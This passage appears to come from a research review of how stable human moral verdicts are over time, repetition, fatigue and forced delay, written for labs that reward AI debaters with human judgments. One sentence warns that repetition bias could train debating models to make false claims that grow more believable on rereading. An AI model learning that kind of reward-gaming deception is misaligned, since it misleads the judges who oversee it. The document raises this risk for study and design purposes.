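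In both studies slower answers were, if anything, less stable. On the divisive pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' study, people took a median of eight seconds to give answers that departed from their usual choice and six seconds to give answers that matched it. Excluding answers that took less than nine seconds did not make the remaining answers more stable, so haste is unlikely to be the main cause of instability. But we cannot conclude that thinking longer makes verdicts worse, because participants chose how long to think. People take longer over close calls and answer them less consistently, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra seconds helped. We also can't infer much about how someone would judge after a week from the effect of a few extra seconds with a table of patient details.

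### Four groups and two explanations

Keswani and colleagues also asked whether people were changing the way they decided. For each person and session they fitted a statistical model that predicted the 60 choices from the patients' details. They then compared the models from different sessions, counting how often they would pick the same patient in thousands of new pairs and correcting for agreement by chance. Dividing people at the median on both this measure and the stability of their repeated answers gave four groups:

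| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Complexity of the models over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started lowest and fell |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started higher and fell |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | High, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Highest, and stayed high |

If *w*ₖ is the share of a person's decisions that the model attributes to detail *k*, complexity is the entropy of these shares, −Σ *w*ₖ ln *w*ₖ. It is 0 for someone who looks only at life years gained and about 2.1 for someone who gives all eight details equal weight.

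Suppose a judge starts out weighing life years, waiting time, dependents and the risk of rejection, and by the last session is choosing almost entirely by life years. She may have grown tired of comparing sixteen entries sixty times and fallen back on one that was easy to compare. Or the early cases may have helped her work out what she cares about, since people often form their preferences while choosing. Keswani and colleagues suggest that an AI system should learn from her earlier choices, which took everything into account, if she was tired, and from her later ones if she was settling her views.

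Her choices are the same in both stories, so no analysis of choices alone can show which is true. Her answers also become more stable in both, which is another reason not to treat rising stability as a sign of reflection. Ordinary tiredness is a little less likely because the sessions lasted about 22 minutes and the participants had a day or more to recover. But boredom with the whole exercise could carry over from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. A judge who can explain why waiting time no longer matters to her gives better evidence of reflection than one who has only stopped using it, though she may have made up the explanation afterwards.

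For the people in the last row of the table, Keswani and colleagues found large shifts in how much weight the fitted models gave to each detail. Random variation in answers could produce much of this, even if people's principles never changed. A model fitted to 60 noisy choices will spread its weights over irrelevant details, and will spread them differently next time. Boerstler and colleagues found that their participants' models agreed less from session to session than those of a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly. A fairer comparison would have been a simulated person who followed one rule but slipped on a tenth of the choices.

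The effect of time is better evidence of real drift. If a person's answers varied only because of noise, answers given a week apart should differ no more than answers given a day apart. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between models trained on different sessions with the same person fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session usually made more mistakes the further ahead it had to predict. Something besides random error was changing in these people, but it could as easily have been their patience as their values.

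### Do people have an opinion to measure?

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what unstable answers mean. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, examined a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides, but answers given four years apart agreed about as well as those given two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced less agreement. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the answers fitted a model in which a minority held firm views and everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin. Converse later called these random answers non-attitudes, opinions people gave because an interviewer had asked for them.

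Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the changing answers to vague questions instead. He argued that a person with a fixed view answers a vague question differently each time because she reads it differently. When he allowed for this kind of error in the same survey, he found that the underlying attitudes were very stable. Well-informed people's answers also contained nearly as much error as everyone else's, which is hard to explain if the error comes from having no opinion.

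Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected the assumption that a person either has a single true attitude on an issue or has none. They argued that people hold a mix of considerations, many of which conflict, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. When Zaller and Feldman asked respondents what they had been thinking about as they answered, many mentioned points on both sides, and those respondents were more likely to give a different answer later.

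For a lab that wants to reward considered verdicts, it matters a great deal which account fits moral debates. If a judge has no view about the kidney, averaging ten of her verdicts is like averaging ten coin tosses. If she has a view but the question is vague, better wording and a few repetitions should recover it. If she draws on a mixture of considerations, repetition samples more of them, but only those already in her head. This last account also fits the worry about closing images, because the six Christmases will be fresh in her mind if she votes right after reading about them.

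Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, gave Achen's side further support. They averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad issue, and found that the averages were far more stable than single answers, approaching the stability of party loyalty. If people had answered at random, the averages would have been as unpredictable from one survey to the next as the single answers. But the averages measured a general leaning, on something like economic policy. A judge's steady leaning towards helping the young may not settle whether this man, who has waited six years, should lose the kidney.

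Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned the dispute into a contest between two models. In one, which they call active updating, each answer starts from the last one and adds whatever has happened since:

answer now = previous answer + new influence

In the other, which they call settled dispositions, each answer is a temporary departure from a fixed baseline:

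answer now = personal baseline + passing influence

The models make different predictions about a third answer. Suppose a judge favours the man in January and the woman in February. If she has updated, only her February answer should help to predict her answer in March. If she has a settled baseline, her January answer should be as good a guide as her February one, since each is a noisy reading of that baseline. Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the long-running American General Social Survey, and found that the settled-baseline model usually fitted better. Most of the change they saw was temporary. Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young, and on high-profile issues and public behaviour such as going to church.

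A settled disposition in this sense doesn't have to be a strong opinion. Kiley and Vaisey stress that how much people's answers vary is separate from whether the variation lasts, so someone can have a fixed baseline and still give very different answers around it.

Later work has softened the contrast. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and reports that lasting personal change is common but usually small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses longer-running surveys and points to growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life transitions. A debate judge who waits a week is unlikely to go through such a transition in that time. Unless she meets a new argument or thinks hard about the question in between, these surveys suggest that her second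 verdict will mostly be another measurement of the same baseline.

### Separating noise from change with three rounds

With only two rounds of answers, researchers cannot distinguish noise from real change, because both lower the correlation between the rounds. With a third round, they can estimate each. Heise (1969) set out the method in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation*.

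Call the correlations between the rounds *r*₁₂, *r*₂₃ and *r*₁₃. Let *ρ* be the reliability of an answer, meaning the share of the differences between people's answers that reflects differences in their underlying views. Let *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₃ be the correlations between the underlying views themselves, which equal 1 if nobody really changes. Noise weakens each observed correlation once by the factor *ρ*, however long the gap, while real change accumulates from round to round:

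*r*₁₂ = *ρ* × *s*₁₂

*r*₂₃ = *ρ* × *s*₂₃

*r*₁₃ = *ρ* × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels everything except the reliability:

*ρ* = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report an *r*₁₂ of 0.66 and an *r*₂₃ of 0.74 for their dilemmas, but not how well the first ratings predicted the third. Everything depends on that missing number:

| If *r*₁₃ were | Reliability of one answer | Correlation of underlying views, first to third round | Interpretation |
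|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 | No noise, all the change is real |
| 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 | Mostly noise, with some real change |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | All noise, nobody really changed |

We can guess *r*₁₃ from Rehren's slope of −0.39. If the ratings were about equally spread out in each round, *r*₁₃ would be between roughly 0.61 and 0.67, which is close to the middle row. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the real figure.

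The method rests on assumptions that could easily fail in moral debates. It treats the errors in different rounds as independent, but a judge who remembers her last answer may repeat it along with its errors, which can make her look more reliable than she is. It also counts any change that carries over from one round to the next as real, so the effects of a bad month at work would be mistaken for a change of view. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the second and third ratings agreed better than the first and second on all six dilemmas. People may have been settling their views, or they may just have remembered more of what they had said.

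A judge's underlying view also includes her lasting biases, and no number of rounds will separate those from her considered verdict. Three rounds can still keep a lab from misreading a change of vote. Suppose a fifth of the judges vote differently after a week's delay. If most of them return to their original answer when they vote again some days later, the delay has mostly added noise. If they keep their new answer, the change at least deserves the further tests for fatigue, forgetting and social pressure.

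### A second opinion from oneself

If most of the instability is noise, averaging a judge's answers should help, and on factual questions it does. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked for a second guess, immediately or three weeks later. The second guesses were less accurate than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either.

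The average of two guesses can be more accurate than either one because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the true figure is 36% and someone guesses 30% and then 50%, her guesses are wrong by 6 and 14 points, but their average of 40% is wrong by only 4. If she guesses 40% and then 50%, both guesses are too high, and their average is wrong by 9 points, compared with 4 for her first guess.

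Waiting made the second guess more useful. Vul and Pashler estimated that asking oneself again at once gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and that asking again after three weeks gave about a third. People had probably forgotten their first guess and so relied on it less. Waiting could also help a judge forget her old verdict on a debate, but she could forget the arguments too, so she would have to reread the debate before voting again.

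Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, found a way to make a second guess more independent of the first without a delay. People estimated the dates of historical events. Some then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate, a technique based on the older advice to "consider the opposite". Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more for them than for people who simply guessed again.

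We don't know how much of this carries over to the kidney. A date has a true value that can lie between two guesses, but there is no midpoint between giving the kidney to the man and to the woman. A lab could ask the judge how strongly she favours each patient and average her ratings, which would also keep information that a vote loses. The averages would almost certainly be more stable than single ratings. But they would be closer to her considered verdict only if her errors fell on both sides of it, and without an answer key nobody can check that as Vul and Pashler could.

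Researchers can check whether considering the opposite brings a factual estimate closer to the truth, but they can't check a moral verdict this way, and a judge who has just been told to assume she was wrong may change her vote to oblige the experimenter. A debate also gives her the other side's case already, so the exercise may add little. It would be most useful if it led her to an argument that neither debater had made, which a lab could look for by asking her to write down her reasons.

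Repeating a plain vote helps little on close cases, where help is most needed. A judge gives the same answer 99% of the time on an easy pair of patients. Suppose she has only a 60% chance of voting in line with her considered verdict on a close pair. The majority of three independent votes would match that verdict 65% of the time, and the majority of nine only 73%. A lab could spend its money better by treating a judge's split votes as a sign of a close call, giving the debaters a smaller reward for winning it, and putting the case to other people.

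## Fatigue and repetition: how verdicts drift over many cases

A lab that rewards repeated verdicts needs its judges to read a great many debates, each two or three times. If reading so many debates shifts verdicts in one direction, a later verdict will partly reflect how much the judge has already read. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from parole hearings.

### Parole before and after lunch

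Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 requests a day, most of them for parole, and spent about six minutes on each. Two meal breaks split the day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

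Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges chose the easier option, which was to refuse the prisoner's request. Favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2) and came with longer written decisions (90 words against 47), so refusing seems to have been less work. But nobody measured how tired or hungry the judges were. The pattern is evidence of fatigue only if the cases heard late in a session were as strong as those heard early.

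Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) doubted that the cases were heard in random order. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a parole judge, and learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline in success rates remained after they controlled for representation. The gap between the two groups is also too small to explain the whole decline, since even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no later one did, the success rate would fall only from 35% to 15%.

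Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, objected to the size of the effect. Psychologists often measure a difference between two groups in standard deviations, written *d*, and call anything above 0.8 large. A drop from 65% to 5% corresponds to a *d* of 1.96, while laboratory estimates of the effect of mental depletion were 0.25 at most.

He then simulated a judge who never tires and never makes a mistake. Her cases arrive in random order, but she avoids starting one that would run past the end of the session. Since favourable rulings take longer, few of them fit into the last minutes. With five minutes left, she has time for only 12% of the cases that would end in a favourable ruling, but for 46% of the others. About 36% of all requests succeed, so among the cases that still fit, the share of favourable rulings is

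0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The rate of favorable rulings has fallen by almost two-thirds, although the judge has become no stricter. The long case she put off then opens the next session and raises that session's rate. This explanation requires her to guess how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges knew nothing about the next case. However, Glöckner also got a downward slope without assuming any foresight, when he allowed for a slight correlation between successive rulings and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done.

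Two of the original researchers have since returned to the same setting with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings, including those at the end of each session. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30%. The role of lawyers did not explain the decline, and there was little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length. So a case's position probably matters, but much less than the famous figures suggest.

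Meier and colleagues also checked who later returned to prison. If the order of cases was as good as random, they estimate that raising a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point lowered his chance of returning by 0.6 points. On that estimate, many of the late refusals were mistakes, at least if the judges wanted to prevent further crime.

### Nurses, loan officers and army doctors

The strongest test of decision fatigue in the workplace found no evidence of it. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) examined records from a Swedish medical helpline, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. They chose their analysis before they saw the data. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap in the early afternoon, when both take calls from the same queue. By then, nurses on the morning shift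 had worked for six and a half hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had taken about four.

Tiredness is expected to make nurses fall back on habit, so Andersson and colleagues checked how often each nurse gave her usual rating for a given type of complaint. They also checked whether ratings became more cautious. The two shifts barely differed on either measure. Nurses also did not rely more on habit or rate more cautiously just before a break than just after one. Software guided the nurses through each call, which may have given them protection against the effects of tiredness that a debate judge would lack.

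In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19% at around six in the evening. People who ring in the evening, when clinics have closed, may have more urgent problems, so a researcher could easily mistake this rise for nurses growing more cautious as they tire.

This problem affects a much larger study, *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), which covers two million visits to Israeli army clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at eight in the morning and 8% at four in the afternoon. Gutman and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue, but soldiers did not come at random times, and those who woke up ill may have gone straight to the clinic. Antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections showed no consistent trend, although an earlier study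 had found that they rose as doctors tired.

Evidence from a bank is harder to dismiss. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (2021) reports that credit officers approved fewer requests around midday than early or late in the day. An electronic system assigned the cases effectively at random, so the officers could not have left the weaker ones for midday. But approvals recovered in the afternoon, when officers had made even more decisions, so a simple build-up of fatigue doesn't explain the pattern well either.

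### Half an hour of hard work

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, according to which self-control uses up a limited supply of mental energy. In the original experiments, people seemed to do worse on a task after a few minutes of resisting temptation. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, write that their early review of such experiments found an average effect of *d* = 0.62, but that another team corrected for bias and found an effect close to zero.

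Large replications then found very small effects. One, with 23 laboratories, found a *d* of 0.04. *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect* reports 0.10 from 12 laboratories. Vohs and colleagues (2021) found 0.06, which their planned analysis could not distinguish from zero.

*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a much longer first task. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes looking away from flashes on a screen instead of towards them, then took a test of how well they could hold back a response. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35. This means a tired person picked at random would do worse than a rested one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if tiredness made no difference.

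Baumeister, who originated the theory, and Inzlicht, a prominent critic, both accept this result. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister says it should settle the case in his favour. Inzlicht replies in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that the experiment produced ordinary tiredness, which makes people less willing to try rather than less able. A debate judge's lab can largely ignore this disagreement, because both men now expect prolonged effort to matter much more than a few minutes of it.

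People who feel worn out may perform as well as before. In *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion*, Mlynski, Roth and colleagues (2025) gave half of 172 people a series of hard tasks. That half felt depleted but did no worse than the others on a later test of attention, whether or not they could earn a bonus for doing well. A judge's report that she is tired is therefore weak evidence that her verdicts have suffered, though none of these experiments measured moral verdicts. A long session of debates may well dull a judge's attention a little, but the evidence gives no reason to expect a collapse like the one in the first parole study.

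### Annotators who contradict themselves

People who label text for AI systems do work that resembles debate judging, and researchers sometimes give them the same item twice. Computational linguists call the consistency of their answers intra-annotator agreement, which is another term for response stability. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues found that studies in their field rarely report it. In their own experiments on four labelling tasks, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

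Annotators seem more likely to contradict their own earlier judgments on items they disagree about with each other. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. The further apart the original scores on a text had been, the more an annotator's own score tended to change. A lab can therefore find unstable cases more easily by asking two judges once each than by bringing one judge back.

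The two annotators' second-round scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with her own first-round scores. They may have come to understand the task better, or their first scores may have included slips that they didn't repeat. In either case, a lab would have been wrong to treat every change from these annotators' first scores as an error.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking annotators' self-consistency, particularly on subjective tasks. Two people can reasonably disagree about the best flavour of ice cream, but each should give the same answer when asked again. Measuring self-consistency makes sense, but a lab that dismissed inconsistent judges might lose some of its most careful ones. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people whose choices depended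 on more of the patients' details contradicted themselves more, even after allowing for how close the choice was in each case.

### Wrongdoing looks milder the second time

Seeing a case again can also make people judge it more leniently. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, showed people short descriptions of bad behaviour and later asked them to rate these along with new ones. Across seven experiments with about 3,300 people, participants judged an act less unethical if they had read about it before. Repeated descriptions also upset them less, and those whose feelings faded most became most lenient. Asking people to judge by reason instead of emotion weakened the effect.

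Reading about a wrongdoing repeatedly can make it seem less unethical, and this effect can last for weeks outside the laboratory. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) sent 607 Americans text messages during their daily lives with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated these acts as less unethical than acts they had not read about, and more repetitions generally made them more lenient. Repetition also made invented headlines seem truer.

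Averaging leaves any bias in place, and this one grows with every repetition. Suppose a judge rates how wrong it would be to pass over the man who has waited six years, on a scale from 0 to 100. Her ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, and each further reading lowers them by 2 points. If her first reaction is right on average, the mean of *n* ratings is too low by *n* − 1 points, and

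typical error = √(100/*n* + (*n* − 1)²)

| Ratings averaged | Random error | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 7 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 11 | 11.4 |

Averaging four ratings is better than using one, but averaging twelve is worse. The decline would probably level off in practice, so more repetitions would be worthwhile, but some bias would remain no matter how many ratings the lab averaged.

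The bias might favor one side of a debate. Bob accuses the hospital of breaking a promise, which may trouble the judge less each time she reads it. Alice mostly describes a benefit, so her case depends less on outrage. If either of them includes a false survival figure, rereading may make it more believable. No one has tested this on debates, but a lab that rewarded models based on verdicts from a third reading could train them to avoid moral accusations and to make false claims that become more believable when reread.

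The number of times the judge has read about a broken promise has no bearing on how wrong it is. If rereading the same words makes her more lenient when she has thought of no new reason, she has got used to the wrong rather than reconsidered it. The milder rating may still be closer to the considered verdict, since her first reaction may have been too strong, as with the six Christmases, and a calmer reading may correct it.

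### Arranging a session to tell fatigue from reflection

Suppose a lab shows judges the kidney debate at the start of one Monday's session and at the end of the next Monday's. Support for Alice rises from 40% to 62%, and the lab credits a week of reflection. If it had assigned both readings to random positions, it might have seen this:

| | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
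| First reading | 40% | 50% |
| Second reading | 52% | 62% |

A late position adds ten points on either reading, so fatigue or something else about being late accounts for ten of the 22 points. The other 12 could come from reflection, forgetting or re-exposure. To isolate re-exposure, the lab could have some judges read the debate three times on the first Monday and others once, then ask everyone to vote a week later, so that both groups have the same time to think. If those who read it three times favour Alice more, the extra readings are likely to be responsible, though these judges will also remember the debate better. Planting a false figure in the debate would help separate familiarity from memory, because better memory should help judges notice the error, while familiarity should make them more inclined to believe it.

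Judges should be rested before any repeat that counts towards the reward. A short break may not be enough, and doing the repeat on another morning is safer. Sessions also need a limit, but the evidence doesn't show what it should be, since nurses took 26 calls without measurable change and volunteers tired within 40 minutes of a much duller task. A lab could find its own limit by placing debates with known flaws at random positions in a session and seeing when judges begin to miss them.

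Each session should be limited to a fixed set of debates that every judge finishes. If judges can stop when they like, they may put off the long debates until the next session, and the lab would then find the same false drift as in Glöckner's simulation. The lab should also keep the last cases in its analysis.

The written reasons that Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting can also reveal fatigue. The parole judges wrote less when they refused, but a refusal may need less explanation, so it is more useful to compare early and late reasons for the same verdict. If a judge's reasons for choosing Alice grow shorter over the session and she stops mentioning the promise, she is probably simplifying. Some participants in the kidney study may have done the same when their choices came to depend on fewer details. The lab should ask for reasons at every reading, because writing them may make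 the judge think harder.

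## Making people wait before they judge: experiments on delay and extra thinking time

A night's rest protects a judge from fatigue, but a lab that pays for delayed verdicts also hopes she will use the time to think. Psychologists have tested this by making some people wait before they answer and letting others answer at once. Most of their waits last from fifteen seconds to two minutes. Economists who study bargaining have tried ten minutes and a full day, and researchers who study persuasion have gone back to people after a month or two.

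### Two minutes with a good argument or a bad one

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, varied both the waiting time and the quality of an argument. They had 142 people read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, by mutual consent and with contraception. Each person then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved as a defence against unhealthy offspring, so it is a poor guide when no child can result. The weak argument was that the siblings' lovemaking adds to the love in the world. Half the participants rated the siblings' behaviour straight away, and half had to think for two minutes first.

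People who answered at once gave similar ratings whichever argument they had read. Among people who waited two minutes before answering, those who had read the strong argument were more lenient than those who had read the weak one. Reflection should produce this pattern, but the effect was small. It accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, and chance would produce an effect at least this large in roughly one in fifty experiments of this size.

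Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, repeated the experiment with 347 students in Brno, which gave them about a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large. The students rated the behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable):

| | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
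| Answer after two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The wait did not change how persuasive the strong argument was. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which has the same title as the original paper, reports a second replication with 717 students. This time the strong argument persuaded people slightly more than the weak one, but two minutes of thought again did not widen the gap.

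The Czech students condemned the siblings much more firmly than the original participants had, and 65% of those in the first replication chose one of the two lowest ratings. Herec and colleagues suggest that people with a fixed view of a taboo are hard to persuade however long they think. The students also barely distinguished the strong argument from the weak one, and a delay can't magnify a difference that people don't notice. A lab that plants flaws in its debates should therefore check that judges can find them when asked to look, or it won't be able to interpret a null result.

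In Paxton and colleagues' other experiment, people who had just worked through deceptive arithmetic puzzles were more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two attempts to repeat this result, both of which failed.

A short wait may still matter to people who have just read arguments against their own view. Corral and Rutchick (2023) used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Most people accept pulling a switch that sends the trolley towards one person, but not pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Some participants simply waited two minutes before judging, and their verdicts matched those of people who answered at once. Others read nine arguments against the usual verdict and ticked the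 ones they were considering. In the switch case, these arguments made people less willing to permit the sacrifice, especially if the two minutes came after the arguments. The ratings run from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible):

| Order of events | First run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, verdict | 4.38 | 4.34 |
| Wait, arguments, verdict | 4.38 | 4.27 |
| Arguments, wait, verdict | 3.94 | 3.73 |

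Corral and Rutchick think that people used the two minutes to go over the arguments, though they warn that the differences are small. They did not vary the quality of the arguments, so the wait might have strengthened the effect of bad ones just as much. In the footbridge case, where first reactions are stronger, neither the arguments nor the wait reliably changed verdicts.

In two other experiments, Corral and Rutchick gave some people a mixture of arguments for and against the usual verdict, without a delay. In the switch case, the mixture moved people about as far as opposing arguments alone did. Arguments for the usual verdict had no effect, probably because people had already thought of them. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reading the other side's case, and a debate already gives the judge both sides.

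### Philosophers told to take their time

Making people wait would also be worthwhile if it made their verdicts depend less on accidents, such as which speaker came last. Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a good test of whether reflection does this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait fifteen seconds after reading before answering. This half took about twice as long as the rest, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case.

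Schwitzgebel and Cushman had every participant judge two trolley-style cases in random order. One was the switch case, and in the other somebody pushed a man into the trolley's path or dropped him there through a trapdoor. On a seven-point scale of badness, participants rated the switch case 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, as if they were matching it to the worse case. The researchers found no sign that reflection reduced this effect or that philosophers were less prone to it, although their sample was large enough to reveal even a small difference.

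People told to reflect rated the two cases as equally bad 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the others. Reflection changed their verdicts, but it did not reduce the effect of the order in which they saw the cases. A lab that measured reflection by counting changed verdicts would have missed this and concluded that reflection had worked.

The instruction to reflect also made no measurable difference to the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Across this and a similar scenario about a nuclear meltdown, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the text described how many people would "be saved", and 79% did when it described the same outcomes by how many would "die".

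Fifteen seconds is much less than a week, but the order of the cases also affected philosophers who had had years to reflect. Forty percent of the philosophers said they had already held a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the moral principle behind it, and order affected them no less than their colleagues. Other researchers have since confirmed that order sways philosophers, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

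Some of the influence could be legitimate, since someone who has just thought about pushing a man to his death may notice something about the switch case that she would otherwise have missed. But whether Alice or Bob speaks last in the kidney debate has no bearing on who should get the kidney. The lab can cancel that effect more easily by showing each order to half of its judges than by making them all wait.

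Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought*, tried several ways of making people reflect, including forced delays and requests for reasons. In five studies with more than 1,800 people, judgments about well-known philosophical cases were much the same as when people simply answered. This may be good news, since quick answers to such cases may already be close to what a little thought would produce, but it gives labs no reason to make people wait.

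### First answers and second answers

The expectation that extra time will change moral verdicts comes in large part from Greene's dual-process theory. On this theory, when killing one person would save several others, a fast emotional reaction makes us reluctant to kill, and slower reasoning about consequences may then override that reaction. If so, people in a hurry should refuse to kill more often than people with time to think.

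Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Intuitive Greater Good*, tested Greene's dual-process theory by asking people for two answers to each dilemma. People gave the first against a deadline while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which left them little capacity for reasoning. They then saw the dilemma again and answered with no time limit. Most second answers repeated the first, and most people who finally chose to save the greater number had already made that choice under pressure. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, used the same method in seven studies of economic games and reached a similar conclusion about selfish and generous choices. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepted that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, though he still thinks they involve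 distinct emotional and rational processes.

People may repeat an answer just to be consistent, so two-response experiments could underestimate how much thinking changes answers. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem, and the differences are still small. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 48.6% of answers favoured the greater good under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay, a gap that chance could easily explain. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* reports an experiment with about 1,500 people. On longer questions, those under pressure took 21 seconds on average and those made to wait took 49. The two groups' moral judgments and stated values barely differed.

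Deliberation did change answers in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, where the share favouring the greater good fell from 52.9% when 119 people answered intuitively to 43.7% when they deliberated. The dual-process theory predicts the opposite. In earlier time-pressure experiments, according to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, haste sometimes made people less willing to sacrifice one person for many, sometimes made them more willing, and sometimes had no effect.

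A shift in either direction would not show whether the slower verdicts were better. Researchers who treat greater willingness to sacrifice one person as a sign of reflection have built their own conclusion into the measure, the mistake Rawls wanted to avoid when he defined a competent judge. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* has a main finding that is more useful to a lab. People who had to think about the reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral norms but did not take longer to answer, so the content of their thinking, rather than extra time, changed their judgments.

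### Waiting for anger to pass

Delay has worked most clearly in bargaining, where the person deciding is often angry. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often turn down low offers, giving up money to punish a proposer they think has treated them unfairly.

Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, had some players wait about ten minutes before responding to an offer. Players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 60% to 80% after the wait. That is a much larger change than any of the experiments with moral dilemmas produced.

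A longer wait has had weaker effects. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015), in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, ran a large internet experiment with a 24-hour delay. The delay reduced rejections of unfair offers when players bargained over tickets for a lottery with large prizes, but not when they bargained over ordinary sums of cash. So even in bargaining, a lab can't assume that a day's delay will have a larger effect than a ten-minute one, or any effect at all.

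Waiting helps with anger because anger fades by itself. The player only has to calm down, not find a new argument or notice a bias. Forgetting does her no harm, since the offer is a single number that the experimenter can show her again. In the earlier model of a judge's lean, her anger is a large, short-lived reaction on top of a fairly settled view. Waiting would also help the kidney judge if a quarrel that morning had put her in a bad mood. It would help much less if she had missed a weak step in Alice's argument, because that step would be just as easy to miss the next day.

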